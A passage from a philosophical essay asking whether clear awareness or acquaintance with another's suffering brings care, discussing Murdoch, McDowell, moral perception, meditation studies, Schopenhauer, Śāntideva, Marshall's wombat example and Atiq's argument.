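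Murdoch calls what M does "attention", a term from the French philosopher and Christian mystic Simone Weil. In *Reflections on the Right Use of School Studies*, Weil (1951) observes that pupils who are told to pay attention frown, hold their breath and stiffen their muscles, and two minutes later cannot say what they were paying attention to. She describes real attention as a "negative effort" in which we suspend our own thoughts and wait for the object, keeping what we already know within reach but out of the way. She blames bad translations and mistakes in geometry on seizing an idea too soon.

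Weil thought that loving one's neighbour takes the same ability. In a legend she retells, the Holy Grail belongs to the first person who asks its wounded guardian, "What are you going through?" For Weil, loving someone who is suffering means being able to ask this and seeing him as a man like ourselves, not as a specimen of the unfortunate. She says warmth of heart and pity are not enough. She also believed that an hour spent failing to solve a geometry problem could one day make a person better able to help someone in affliction.

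Murdoch dropped the religious side of this idea and made attention more of an activity, which she called "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". She thought the main obstacle to it was fantasy. She took from Freud a picture of the mind as a largely mechanical system of selfish energy, which makes up consoling stories and hides what is really there. Fantasy isn't quite the same as self-interest. For years M responds to a false picture of D because she is jealous, not because she is trying to get anything out of her.

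Murdoch called getting the self out of the way "unselfing", and thought that beauty in art or nature could bring it about. In her novel *The Bell*, the unhappy Dora looks at a Gainsborough in the National Gallery and realises that the painting is something real outside herself, which she cannot absorb into her fantasies. Gomes (2026), in *Iris Murdoch on God, Good, and the Limits of Science*, suggests that people with no interest in art might think instead of how awareness of a loved one's needs can move them to act. A committed Freudian could reply that such experiences are only the mind's own energy in disguise. Gomes thinks that Murdoch had no argument that would force such a sceptic to back down and did not mean to offer one, because she relied on the experience being familiar.

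Attention can fail at several points. A woman may not notice that her neighbour is distressed, and so never try to attend to him. She may try, but find her mind returning to an old grievance. Or she may keep her mind on him and still see him wrongly. The first failure is the hardest to correct by Murdoch's method, because a person can't decide to look again at something she never noticed.

Murdoch usually writes as if our efforts of attention gradually shape our whole way of seeing, but her own theory of the mind suggests that fantasy shapes much of it. Lawrence Blum and Martha Nussbaum add that she neglects social influences. We pick up stereotypes about race and class without choosing them, and they affect how we see people we have never met. M presumably learned her snobbery from her society. To correct it, she may need to know something about that society, which she won't learn just by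 quieting her ego.

Christopher Mole raises a different difficulty, that Murdoch seems committed to thinking that the attempt to become good essentially involves attention to oneself, which is the last thing she wanted. M does begin by examining her own jealousy. This seems harmless, since she examines it in order to discount it, much as she might clean her glasses. But it means that a creature with vivid perception and no capacity to suspect its own biases could not do what M does. (A creature that was never jealous wouldn't have to.)

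### Vision done well

Gomes argues in *Iris Murdoch* that Murdoch did not believe good people have an extra faculty, though the phrase "moral vision" suggests one. The phrase might mean seeing moral things, as colour vision is seeing colours, or seeing in a moral way, as blurry vision is seeing blurrily. Gomes finds some truth in both readings but thinks each puts too much weight on the division between the moral and everything else.

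Murdoch says that fantasy can hide a blade of grass from us just as it hides a person, and grass is hardly a moral subject. The words that help M to see D properly, such as "spontaneous", are also quite ordinary. Murdoch held that we can deepen our grasp of a concept indefinitely, and she thought this might well be true of "red" as well as of moral concepts. So on Gomes's reading, Murdoch thinks there is no distinctively moral vision, "only vision", and people see well or badly. Seeing another person well means looking at them justly and lovingly.

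Murdoch means more by vision than bare sensation, so this reading of her gives less support than it seems to for the view that consciousness brings ethics with it. On this reading, a perceiving mind would need no new faculty to become moral, only the removal of whatever blocks its view. But the mantis shrimp's extra light-sensitive cells would not help it to see anyone justly, because what we see also depends on our concepts and our whole outlook. An ornithologist and a bored suburbanite, for example, experience the same bird differently.

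Murdoch was also pessimistic about ordinary consciousness. She wrote that objectivity and unselfishness "are not natural to human beings". In her view, the human mind left to itself produces fantasy, and seeing another person clearly is a rare achievement. Her view therefore does not support the universal reading, on which every conscious being has some ethical orientation. It fits the threshold reading better, with a threshold that most people seldom reach.

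### McDowell on what a situation requires

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, develops a similar idea into an account of what virtue is, using kindness as his example. A kind person reliably does the kind thing when a situation calls for it, and she does it for that reason, not from the blind instinct with which a lioness defends her cubs. She must therefore be aware that the situation calls for it. McDowell describes this awareness as a reliable sensitivity to a certain sort of requirement. She need not think of her action as kind, as long as she sees it as the thing to do.

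This shows at most that kindness involves a kind of knowledge. McDowell then argues that kindness is that knowledge:

1. When someone acts from kindness, the fact that the situation requires the act is her whole reason for it. If she also needed an incentive, such as a good reputation, the act would not be a kind one.
2. Her sensitivity to the requirement therefore explains the act completely.
3. A virtue is the state that explains the acts in which it shows itself.
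4. So kindness is the sensitivity.

Kindness needs other virtues. Suppose a manager's decision will upset one employee, but another employee has a right to it. If the manager noticed only the hurt feelings, she would do the wrong thing. McDowell concludes that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all, and that virtue is a single, complex ability to recognise what situations require.

McDowell thinks that such an ability does not consist in knowing and applying rules, as many people assume, because however carefully we wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would strike us as wrong in some cases. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to show that even arithmetic depends on more than rules. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" gets as far as 1000 and then writes 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is going on as before. Nothing in his earlier answers ruled this out. We can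 rely on each other to continue correctly because we share a sense of what counts as similar. McDowell thinks that ethical judgement depends on the same sort of agreement and is still a matter of getting things right. He admits that ethics differs significantly from mathematics in having hard cases, where we often say "But don't you see?" to people who do not.

McDowell's most distinctive claim is that a virtuous person sees no reason against doing what virtue requires. If courage requires her to stay in the face of danger, she no longer sees the danger as any reason to leave, because the requirement has "silenced" it. Most of us would say instead that she weighs the danger and decides that something else matters more. *Virtuous Construal*, which defends McDowell's idea, illustrates the difference with a chocolate cake. On the familiar view, a considerate host can agree that the cake's deliciousness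 is a reason to take another slice, but fairness to her guests easily overrides it. On McDowell's view, once taking the slice would deprive a guest, its deliciousness gives her no reason at all to take it.

McDowell denies that silencing makes brave people inhumanly indifferent to dying, and he allows the size of the risk to affect whether courage requires staying in the first place. He needs silencing to explain Aristotle's distinction between virtue and mere self-control. Someone who overcomes an urge to run away behaves well, but Aristotle thought she fell short of a person who had no such struggle. McDowell argues that if virtuous people merely weighed reasons, it would be hard to say how they differed from self-controlled people.

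### Same facts, different desires

Two guests at a party hear that a friend is in trouble and would be glad of company. One goes to him and the other stays. They appear to know the same thing, so it seems the one who goes must have something extra, such as a stronger desire to help. In that case, virtue can't just be a way of seeing.

McDowell accepts that his theory would be false if two people could see a situation in exactly the same way and only one of them acted well, but he denies that this can happen. Following Aristotle, he says that the guest who stays at the party may in a way perceive what the other guest does, but her wish to enjoy the party has clouded her appreciation of it. He agrees that people often ignore what they judge to be the best reason without this clouding. But for the virtuous guest, the party has stopped counting as a reason, so she hasn't judged that her friend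 outweighs it. Anyone who still feels drawn to the party does not fully share her view.

This reply depends heavily on silencing, because if the guest who goes has simply judged that her friend matters more, the one who stays could have made the same judgement. The reply is also hard to test, a problem that also arose over patients who feel pain without minding it. If every failure to act is evidence of a clouded view, no case could show that seeing clearly is not enough.

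The critic can appeal to David Hume's theory of motivation, on which no belief or perception moves anyone without a desire. On this account, the first guest perceives only that her friend is in trouble, and her desires supply the motivation. McDowell replies that concern for her friend doesn't explain enough, because the same concern could move a guest who believed that on this occasion she ought to stay. To explain why this concern prevailed, and why that was right, we have to bring in her whole conception of how to live. Since no set of rules captures that conception, we can understand it only by coming to see particular situations as she does. An outsider therefore couldn't identify it first, as one might identify hunger, and then add it to a neutral perception.

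I would put the result of this exchange no higher than a draw.

McDowell shows that we could not describe the good guest's desire without mentioning how she sees things, but a Humean can accept this and say that her ways of seeing and wanting developed together. McDowell mentions a subtler objection, that we may notice moral requirements only because someone led us to care about certain things, so that the requirements reflect our emotional make-up and not an independent reality. He says he cannot deal with this objection properly in the essay, though he suspects that it comes from an exaggerated respect for science.

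Even if he could answer it, his account would not show that consciousness brings ethics with it. People acquire the sensitivity he describes through upbringing, against a background of common human nature and shared interests. A conscious being without that upbringing and background might have sharp senses and reason well, yet never acquire it.

### Whether wrongness can be part of an experience

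Murdoch called her talk of vision a metaphor, but some recent philosophers hold that we can literally perceive an act as wrong, much as we perceive a tomato as a tomato. Preston Werner's case of Norma and Pathos, the two onlookers at the burning of a cat, belongs to this debate. His *Moral perception and the contents of experience* (2016) uses psychological research on people like Pathos to argue that the two would have different experiences, and that the best explanation of the difference is that only Norma's experience represents the act as bad.

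The argument assumes that there are moral facts and that we can know about them. Someone who doubts this has an obvious alternative explanation: the two experiences might differ only because Norma is upset. Shepherd and Levy note that her heart races and her skin responds. Her distress could be a reaction to the cat's pain, or to her own rapid judgement that the act is cruel, rather than a perception of badness.

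Werner also has to assume that perception can represent more than simple qualities. Many philosophers think that, strictly speaking, we see only things like colour, shape and movement, and that recognising a tomato is an act of thought. If so, recognising cruelty is certainly an act of thought too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* concludes that much of the debate about seeing moral properties continues wider debates about perception and the mind.

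Justin McBrayer has replied to the objection that a murder and a killing in self-defence may look alike. He points out that we perceive other properties, such as being hot, that have no single look. An experience presents something as hot if things that look like that are normally hot, even if there are exceptions. Wrongness might work in the same way. Shepherd and Levy are unsure that this answers the objection. We would still need to know what "like that" refers to in the moral case, and we can't learn from McBrayer's analogy which features of an experience normally go with wrongness.

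Elijah Chudnoff avoids the problem by arguing that moral seeing takes more than perception. When we hear an oven chime, we may learn from the experience that the oven is hot, but we are aware only of the chime and not of the oven's interior. Chudnoff thinks perception alone would give us a similarly partial awareness when we see that we ought to help a stranger. We can perceive that the stranger needs help, that we are in a position to give it, and that nothing obvious stands in the way. But we can't perceive the general truth that, unless something overrides it, there is a duty to help people. For that we need an intuition, which Chudnoff regards as a conscious experience in its own right. Perception and intuition combine so that we see the stranger's plight as an instance of the general truth.

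According to Chudnoff, we need not have believed the general truth beforehand, so an experience of this kind can correct our moral opinions. This would explain how someone like M might learn from looking again. On this view, though, a being with perfect eyesight and no moral intuitions would see the stranger without recognizing the duty. If intuition has to supply the moral content, then the simple claim that moral capacity is only refined perception is false.

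It is also unclear how much the feel of these experiences matters. Shepherd and Levy raise the worry that an experience might provide moral knowledge only because of the information it carries or its reliable connection with the world. In that case, a state that felt like nothing could be just as good a source. Pathos is as conscious as Norma, so if she sees something he misses, the reason must be her capacity for empathy.

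### Training attention

If Weil's remark about geometry is right, people who train their attention should become better at responding to suffering, and so more helpful. She warned that nobody would find proof of this without first acting on faith, but psychologists have tested a related idea by teaching people to meditate.

Daniel Lim, Paul Condon and David DeSteno (2015), in *Mindfulness and Compassion*, randomly assigned fewer than seventy people to three weeks of training on a phone app. Some learned mindfulness meditation, attending to present experience without judging it, while the others practised cognitive exercises. Each participant later took the last free chair in a waiting room, and an actor came in on crutches, visibly in pain. In the meditation group 37 per cent gave up their seat, compared with 14 per cent of the others. The active control group is a strength of the experiment,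 but in a sample this small the difference is only a handful of people.

The researchers also tested how accurately participants could tell what other people were feeling, and the meditators were no better at it. A clearer view of other people's emotions apparently wasn't why they were more likely to stand up. They may have noticed the woman on crutches sooner or been less absorbed in their own thoughts, which would be consistent with Murdoch's view, but the experiment doesn't show whether they did.

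*The Limited Prosocial Effects of Meditation* (Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil, 2018), a review of randomised trials, gives less reason for optimism. It found a moderate overall improvement in how people felt and behaved towards others. Meditation increased compassion and empathy but had no effect on aggression, prejudice or people's sense of connection with others. Compassion rose only in studies that compared meditators with people on a waiting list, rather than with people given another activity, and only when the meditation teacher was one of the study's authors. Both patterns suggest that expectation and enthusiasm explain some of the benefit.

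The kind of training seems to matter too. In the ReSource Project, a nine-month study in Germany, participants spent separate three-month periods practising attention to the present moment, compassion and gratitude, and understanding other people's points of view. Anne Böckler and colleagues reported in 2018 that the compassion training increased altruistic behaviour more than the attention or perspective training did. This is a problem for the view that clearer awareness is enough by itself to make people morally better.

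In *Minding Your Own Business?* (2021), Michael Poulin and colleagues report two experiments, with 366 and 325 participants, in which a short mindfulness exercise reduced helping among people who thought of themselves as independent and increased it among those who thought of themselves as connected to others. The exercise apparently strengthened whichever outlook people already had.

Murdoch could fairly object that these trials did not test what she meant by attention. M spends a long time thinking about one particular woman, and watching one's breath for a few minutes is a poor substitute for that. The trials are stronger evidence against the general idea that a clearer mind is a kinder one. But if a defender of Murdoch says that only just and loving attention improves conduct, we need to ask whether the improvement comes from the attention or from the justice and love.

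### Whether "accurate" already means "good"

Julius King, a character in Murdoch's novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat*, seems to be a counterexample to her view. He is extremely perceptive about other people and uses what he sees, including their vanity, to manipulate and harm them. If accuracy just means getting the facts right, Julius sees accurately, but this has not made him good.

Murdoch thought that attending to someone, in the sense that matters, meant looking at her justly and lovingly as well as accurately. Learning that she likes chocolate or is afraid of snakes is not enough. Julius's gaze may be accurate, but it isn't just or loving, so he is no longer a counterexample. But the theory now seems to amount only to the claim that people who look at others justly and lovingly are good. Nobody would deny that, and it leaves open whether a clear and detailed awareness of others leads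 to concern for them.

Murdoch's defenders can reply more ambitiously that no standard of accurate vision is free of value. Gomes finds this idea in a passage of Murdoch's that Justin Broackes, another commentator, calls maddeningly difficult. When we recognise that we could see something more truly than we do, we are already measuring our view against an ideal of perfection, and we cannot state in advance what meeting that ideal would involve. Gomes compares this with Donald Davidson's claim that we can attribute beliefs to people only by applying standards of rationality, which have no counterpart in physics. On this account, M is already making an evaluation when she works out whether "juvenile" or "youthful" is the better word for D, rather than first getting the facts right and then adding kindness.

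In *Murdoch on the Sovereignty of Good*, Kieran Setiya attributes to Murdoch a radical form of the view that moral understanding brings motivation with it. He relies on her distinction between two senses of knowing what a word means. Julius can apply the word "humiliated" correctly, as any competent speaker can, but he lacks the deeper grasp of humiliation that would give him a reason to stop. But if the only evidence that someone has this deeper grasp is that other people's humiliation moves him, then we have merely given his concern another name.

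McDowell would not see this circularity as a problem. He argues that we can't demonstrate the rationality of any practice from outside it, whether that practice is virtue or deductive reasoning. This may be a good defence for someone who already shares a moral outlook and wants to know whether to trust it. It is less useful for deciding whether a conscious being must come to have such an outlook, because that requires a description of clear awareness that doesn't already include a moral outlook.

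Part of Murdoch's idea survives without the circle. M had a non-moral reason to distrust her first view of D. Her jealousy would have made her think badly of almost any woman who married her son, so her opinion was a poor guide to what D was like. Correcting for such a bias makes a view more accurate in the ordinary sense and often fairer, but not necessarily more favourable. Susan Wolf points out that we can look lovingly at people while fully recognising their faults, and a mother-in-law who looked again might find that her son's wife really was a bully.

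But Julius may be free of that kind of bias, and he still doesn't care. To show that he fails to see something, we would have to say what he misses, without simply defining seeing to include caring. Marshall and Atiq think he misses the other person's suffering itself, which he can describe correctly without fully knowing it.

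## Whether knowing another's suffering means caring about it

Many people feel that someone who watches another person suffer and thinks it counts for nothing has made a mistake, but it is hard to say what the mistake could be. Julius King has his facts right, and he may not be contradicting himself either, since Sharon Street has argued that even a Caligula could have perfectly coherent values. Street still looks for a strong form of ethical objectivity that doesn't depend on anything mysterious in *Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss* (2016). What she calls the "Holy Grail" would be an account of exactly where the indifferent person goes wrong that also seems right to people who have never studied philosophy.

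Her own proposal, partly inspired by Buddhism, is that everyone has to live with the prospect of losing everything they love, and that the best way to do so may be to take up an ethical perspective. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Atiq answers her challenge by arguing that indifference to suffering is a kind of ignorance, and he wants to show this even to someone who regards morality as a con. He argues that older answers won't persuade such a person because they appeal mainly to people who already care about morality. Platonists say that the callous have not seen the Good, Kantians that they contradict what they must believe in order to act at all, and Hobbesians that they are damaging their own interests. Simon Blackburn doubts that we need an answer, and thinks that philosophers who search for one wish that villains could be refuted as well as locked up.

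### Schopenhauer and Śāntideva

Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, traced all human action to egoism, malice or compassion, and thought that only compassion gives an action moral worth. He also found compassion very puzzling, because my own pain moves me to act because I feel it, yet your pain can move me directly even though I don't feel it. He answered that compassion partly removes the difference between us. He thought we remain convinced throughout that the other person is the one suffering, so he rejected the Italian writer Cassina's explanation of compassion as a brief hallucination in which I mistake your pain for mine.

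His explanation was metaphysical. Following Kant, he held that space and time belong only to the way things appear to us. Without them there could not be many separate things, so beneath the appearances all beings are one. The compassionate person senses this, while the egoist mistakes an illusion for reality. But the account is mysterious. In *Morality from Compassion*, Marshall (2022) reviews a book by Ingmar Persson, who calls this unity "downright incomprehensible". Persson adds that even if you and I were one underneath, I could not feel your pain unless we also shared a consciousness.

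Julian Young objects that Schopenhauer's compassionate person is really an egoist, since the being she helps turns out to be herself. Marshall, in *Schopenhauer on the Content of Compassion*, replies that Schopenhauer allowed for some differences beneath the appearances. Each human being has his or her own character, so our deeper selves overlap without being identical. Marshall also doubts that the objection has much force in any case. We dislike egoists because they disregard other individuals, which the compassionate person doesn't do.

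Śāntideva, a Buddhist monk and poet who lived in India around the early eighth century, argued almost the reverse. He thought the egoist's mistake was to believe in a self at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva*, this view draws on the Buddhist doctrine that impersonal causes and effects can account for our experience without any lasting self. On this doctrine, a person is a collection of parts that we name for convenience, as we do with an army. In three verses of his poem the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, Śāntideva concludes that suffering has no owner. Sufferings "should be warded off simply because they are suffering", and I have no reason to begin with the ones I call mine. He argues that we should prevent either all suffering or none, and since everyone agrees that suffering should be prevented, we should prevent all of it.

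Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, thinks Śāntideva's argument leads to a dilemma. Śāntideva accepts that people exist in the everyday sense, as convenient fictions. If everyday identity matters, an egoist can give priority to tomorrow's toothache because it will be his. If it doesn't matter, he can ask why he should care about that toothache at all. Śāntideva says everyone agrees that suffering should be prevented, but perhaps they agree only because they believe in lasting selves, and would stop caring about the future if they gave up that belief.

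Śāntideva may not have been offering an argument. *The Śāntideva Passage* (Priest, Garfield and Jenkins, 2014) describes three reasonable readings of these verses and reports that specialists disagree about them. *Altruism in the Charnel Ground* (Harris) notes that the rest of the chapter consists of meditations. If these verses are also a meditation, their purpose may be to loosen a reader's attachment to herself over years of practice, and a gap in the logic would matter less.

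### Marshall's wombat

Colin Marshall's book *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018) keeps Schopenhauer's idea that compassion resembles perception but drops the metaphysics. Marshall's central notion is that of being "in touch" with something. A person is in touch with a property of an object when:

1. the object really has the property;
2. the person has a representation of the object that presents it to her in experience; and
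3. this same representation reveals the property to her.

Joshua Blanchard's review *Colin Marshall, Compassionate Moral Realism* describes a case Marshall uses to show why being in touch with things matters. A sighted woman knows the layout of a building well enough to pass a test on it, and then loses her sight. She still knows the same facts, but she is no longer in touch with the building. If she learned to find her way by "flash sonar", which gives her something like a perception of her surroundings, she would regain some of that contact. Marshall thinks being in touch is good in a way that nothing else can replace, much as a new friend doesn't make up for losing an old one.

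To illustrate the third condition, suppose a woman can see colours only as far as the tip of her nose. She looks at a distant rose, which seems colourless to her, and her nose is exactly the same red as the rose. She experiences the rose and that shade of red, but she isn't in touch with the redness of the rose, because she sees the colour on her nose rather than on the rose.

Marshall then imagines two men on a walk who come across a wombat struggling to free its injured leg from a steel trap. The sight pains Rahman, who feels moved to help. Rupert feels no pain and steps back to watch Rahman with cool curiosity. Both men know that the wombat is in pain, and Rupert might know more than Rahman about the nerves in its leg. Marshall claims that only Rahman is in touch with the wombat's pain.

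For this to be right, Rahman's distress has to resemble the wombat's pain in some important way. Marshall relies on a theory like Colin Klein's, on which pain is a command. The wombat's pain amounts to "Stop this!", where "this" is what is happening in its leg. Rahman's distress has the same content and is about the same leg. Bollen and Marshall (2024), in *Empathy vs. Compassion*, give a more everyday case. If Akhil has a headache and Berit feels compassion for him, her compassion includes a felt motivation to get rid of his headache, not one of her own. Compassion in this sense always brings a motive to help, and Berit will act on it unless she has competing motives or her capacity to act is impaired.

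A third man, Ruphurt, poses a problem for this theory. When he sees the wombat, he feels excruciating pain in his own leg, as if it were in a trap, although he knows his leg is fine. Marshall grants that Ruphurt's experience reveals what the wombat's pain is like much more fully than Rahman's does. But he thinks Ruphurt is in the same position as the woman with the red nose. Ruphurt's pain presents his own leg as hurting, not the wombat's, and he might well go home to look for a painkiller.

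Marshall's answer is harder to maintain once we ask how Rahman's distress can be accurate. A command such as "Salute the general!" is neither true nor false. Marshall replies that a command can form part of something true, such as the belief that heeding the wombat's pain would require freeing its leg. But Ruphurt's own pain can also form part of a true belief, that for the wombat it feels like *this*. If a belief can connect Rahman's distress with the wombat, a belief should also be able to connect Ruphurt's pain with it. Ruphurt would then be in touch with the wombat's pain, and more fully than Rahman, without wanting to do anything about it.

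Marshall could insist that Rahman still has something Ruphurt lacks, because Rahman and the wombat want the same thing. That is true, but Ruphurt then lacks a wish for the wombat's pain to stop. Counting that wish as part of the knowledge would bring back the circularity in Murdoch's account.

Blanchard doubts that the theory gives anyone a reason to be moral. He imagines having a faculty that made him acutely aware of how many blades of grass were on his lawn, and sees little reason to want it. He does want to be in touch with suffering, but that seems to be because suffering already matters morally. If so, we can't use the value of being in touch with it to explain why we should care about morality. Blanchard admits that he has no better explanation. His objection also doesn't challenge the link between knowing and caring, since full awareness of suffering could bring concern with it even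 if nobody had any reason to seek such awareness.

### Atiq's argument

Atiq thinks that Marshall has picked the wrong kind of knowledge. Rupert has presumably been hurt before, so he knows what pain is like, and he doesn't need to feel distress on this particular walk in order to know it. If Rupert is ignorant of something, it must be something that his own past pains could not have taught him. Atiq suggests that it is this pain, the wombat's own. His argument, with two people called Ann and Ben, runs as follows:

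1. Directly experiencing a thing is a way of knowing it, and knowing truths about the thing is no substitute.
2. Someone who suffers is acquainted in this way with a particular pain and with a particular felt aversion to that pain.
3. Nothing in the feel of a pain or an aversion marks it as belonging to one particular person.
4. So if Ann were directly acquainted with Ben's pain and Ben's aversion, she would feel them just as she feels her own.
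5. To feel an aversion to a pain in this way is to be averse to it.
6. Therefore anyone directly acquainted with Ben's suffering would necessarily have some motivation to relieve it.

If Ann has no such motivation, it follows that there is something she doesn't know.

The first step is controversial, but Atiq sees it as an advantage that the reasons for the controversy aren't moral. He cites Mark Johnston's example of a person with perfectly reliable blindsight, who forms true beliefs about where things are in a room without seeing anything. She seems to be missing something that anyone who wanted to know the world would want. But many philosophers hold that all knowledge, apart from know-how, is knowledge of truths. They can say that her knowledge is complete even though she is missing an experience. On their view, Atiq has shown at most that indifferent people haven't had certain experiences,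 which we knew already.

The second step depends on counting each pain separately, even when two are exactly alike. If Ann and Ben have exactly similar headaches, there are two headaches, and each person is acquainted with only one of them. Ann could therefore have migraines all her life and still not be acquainted with Ben's.

For the third step, Atiq appeals to David Hume, who reported that whenever he looked inside himself he found heat or cold, love or hatred, pain or pleasure, and never a self that had them. Some philosophers think Hume went too far, so Atiq also offers a weaker claim. Even if we are always dimly aware of being the one who feels, we can imagine two people who share part of a brain and feel a single headache, each taking it to be hers alone. We couldn't imagine this if every headache were marked as belonging to a particular person. Atiq suspects that people who find the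 case inconceivable are confusing two ideas. A headache, unlike the red of an autumn leaf, does seem to need somebody to experience it, but it doesn't follow that only I could have felt my headache.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan may be a real case of this kind. They are conjoined twins whose brains are connected by a band of tissue between their thalami, the regions deep in the brain that relay signals from the senses. When one is hurt, both cry. Krista once announced that her sister had a headache, and immediately afterwards both girls howled at the same moment. But after a fall while sledging, Krista said that she had felt her sister's pain and that it hadn't hurt her, which is a possible counterexample.

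If Krista was fully aware of Tatiana's pain and didn't mind it, a person can know another's pain without being averse to it. Atiq thinks it more likely that Krista felt a milder pain, or that the connection between their brains didn't carry all the emotional information. He points out that both girls eventually cried, according to their mother, but he isn't sure what the case shows. It is also hard to see how the twins' behaviour could show whether they shared one headache, as his argument requires, or had two similar ones with a common cause.

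Even if Krista felt the pain without minding it, Atiq's conclusion would still hold, because it concerns someone who is acquainted with the aversion as well as the pain. But this shows how much the argument depends on including the aversion in step two. A critic may suspect that Atiq gets a motive out of Ann's knowledge only because he put one in. Atiq can reply, with good reason, that Ben's aversion is part of his suffering, so if Ann knew only the pain, she would know only part of what Ben is going through. This improves on the idea that we see people accurately only when we look at them with love, because we can describe Ben's dislike of his own pain without mentioning love, justice or any other ethical notion.

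Ann would gain less than we usually mean by caring about someone. She would want a certain pain to stop because she felt it, much as she wants her own headaches to stop. Atiq denies that this is selfish, because a selfish aim has to refer to oneself. A scientist has a selfish aim if she wants a breakthrough to be hers and hopes that none of her colleagues will make it, but a person in pain usually just wants *this* to stop. Still, Ann's motive wouldn't be about Ben. Schopenhauer and Marshall both think compassion requires experiencing the pain as someone else's, and Ann might not even know that Ben exists. Atiq says he is trying to explain only why a fully informed person would be motivated to do her duty, not why we should praise her for it.

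Ann could also want the pain to stop without helping Ben. She could ask a neurosurgeon to cut the connection, and she would feel better while Ben went on suffering as before.

### Empathy and intellectual courage

Atiq agrees that probably nobody has ever been acquainted with another person's pain. A surgeon may see the damaged tissue, but she doesn't feel what the patient feels. Kind people are as ignorant in this way as callous ones. Atiq thinks an impossibility can still explain something. If Sam fails to win the Fields Medal, the reason may be that the proposition he was trying to prove can't be proved. Likewise, the impossibility of knowing each other's pain may help explain why we all do less for others than we should. But it can't explain why Rahman helps and Rupert doesn't, because it applies to both of them.

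Atiq uses affective empathy, which is feeling something in response to what another feels, to explain that difference. When Ann sees Ben burn his hand and winces, she directly knows only her own distress. But this distress is unpleasant, as direct knowledge of Ben's pain would be, and in the moment it can seem to her that she feels what he feels. Atiq regards her distress as an approximation to the knowledge she can't have. He compares this to physics, where we might never know the fundamental truths but should still prefer theories that come close to them.

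How Ann deals with her distress also reflects her character. Atiq understands intellectual courage as a disposition to hold on to uncomfortable knowledge because one wants to know. Someone who receives a frightening diagnosis can relieve her fear by treating the illness or by refusing to believe the doctor. Ann can likewise ease her distress by helping Ben, which leaves less suffering for her to be aware of, or by taking an "anti-empathy pill", which works just as well but leaves him in pain. Atiq thinks that taking the pill would show the same weakness as believing a convenient falsehood.

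One objection is that we often look away from things, such as a lawn, without being cowardly. Atiq replies that we look away from a lawn because something else interests us more, whereas people often turn away from suffering because they can't bear it. Only the second resembles wishful thinking. This also answers part of Blanchard's worry about the blades of grass, since knowledge of suffering needn't be especially valuable in itself for it to matter how we respond to knowledge that hurts.

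Most people who sit with a dying friend do so because they love him, and don't think of themselves as preserving their knowledge of his suffering. Atiq suggests that the two motives are often mixed, and that wanting to understand what someone is going through is usually already a way of caring about him. That seems right, but it weakens his explanation. If Ann wants to know Ben's pain because she cares about him, then her caring explains her courage, and we still have to explain why she cares.

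Intellectual courage also doesn't guarantee that a person will help. A war reporter might refuse to look away, feel distress at everything she sees, and still do nothing for the people she writes about. She would seem to have as much intellectual courage as anyone. Atiq says that relieving other people's suffering is the only psychologically viable way for an empathic person to face it. This is a claim about what human beings can bear, and the example suggests that some can bear to face suffering without relieving it.

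### Drugs, flight and cruelty

Marshall faces an objection about a different drug, the Intention-Stopper, which leaves compassion intact but prevents people from acting on it. If Rahman took it before his walk, he would be fully in touch with the wombat and would avoid the trouble of freeing it. Marshall's claims are about agents who function well, meaning that their felt motives affect their actions in proportion to the strength of those motives. So he has to explain why Rahman should want to function well. Once Rahman feels compassion, he wants to help and therefore has a reason to refuse the drug. But at breakfast, before the walk, he has no such desire. Marshall wants to show only that moral people aren't dupes, but even this fairly modest aim requires a reason for Rahman to refuse the drug at breakfast.

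The Intention-Stopper separates caring from acting, but not knowing from caring. Rahman on the drug would stand beside the trap, desperately wishing he could move. He isn't indifferent, so his case doesn't refute the claim that indifference is ignorance.

Withdrawal is a more serious problem, since people who find another's suffering unbearable often leave the room. Bollen and Marshall would say that such a person isn't feeling compassion. They distinguish compassion from emotional contagion, in which we catch another's feeling, because a compassionate person's attention and motivation are directed at the other creature. Atiq doesn't think this is enough. Ben is averse to his own state. If Ann's distress makes her want to end her own state, she resembles Ben quite closely, and Marshall needs to explain why her experience is less accurate than Rahman's.

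Some evidence suggests that matching the sufferer's feelings isn't what makes people help. Yoni Ashar and colleagues (2017) distinguished empathic care from empathic distress, and several studies have found that the feelings that lead people to relieve suffering are often slightly pleasant. Anjali Krishnan and colleagues (2016) reported that feeling pain and seeing others in pain produce separable patterns of brain activity. If these findings hold up, the people who help most may be those whose feelings least resemble the sufferer's. This would challenge Marshall's claim that compassion must match its object and Atiq's view that distress is the nearest we can come to knowing another's pain.

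Schopenhauer himself didn't believe that deeper insight always leads people to help more. He thought ordinary compassionate people only partly see through the illusion that individuals are separate. The few who see through it most clearly feel all the world's suffering as their own, including suffering that is merely possible. This makes them loathe the will to live, so they become ascetics and leave moral action behind.

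A sadist may watch his victim closely and picture the pain vividly, and he enjoys it because he knows how bad it is. In Schopenhauer's account, an egoist can treat other people as masks with nothing behind them, but a malicious person wants others to suffer inwardly, so he has to regard their inner lives as no less real than his own. Marshall accepts that on this account the malicious person knows something that the egoist overlooks. He suggests that Schopenhauer could still consider malice the greater error, because the malicious person is more deeply committed to the view that he and his victim are separate. But anyone who rejects Schopenhauer's metaphysics won't regard that view as an error.

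On Marshall's theory, a sadist who feels only delight isn't in touch with his victim's pain, because delight doesn't resemble pain. He knows about the pain only as someone might know the layout of a building they can't see. A sadist who feels some of the pain and enjoys himself anyway is more troubling. People put up with the burn of a chilli or the strain of a steep climb for the pleasure that comes with it, and he might regard a pang of his victim's agony in the same way. Atiq claims only that acquaintance with suffering would bring some motivation to relieve it, and says explicitly that other desires might be stronger, so he has to allow for such a sadist. On his account, someone with complete knowledge of another's suffering couldn't be indifferent to it but could still be cruel.

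Persson instead thinks that simply imagining someone's suffering can make us want to relieve it, whereas malice requires us to already dislike something about the person. If he is right, vivid awareness by itself inclines people towards kindness, and the sadist has an additional, opposing motive. A sadist who chooses strangers at random is a difficult case for this view, unless he dislikes everyone. But Persson is describing how imagination tends to work in humans. He gives no reason to think that every possible mind would respond this way, and psychologists still dispute how far it is true of psychopaths.

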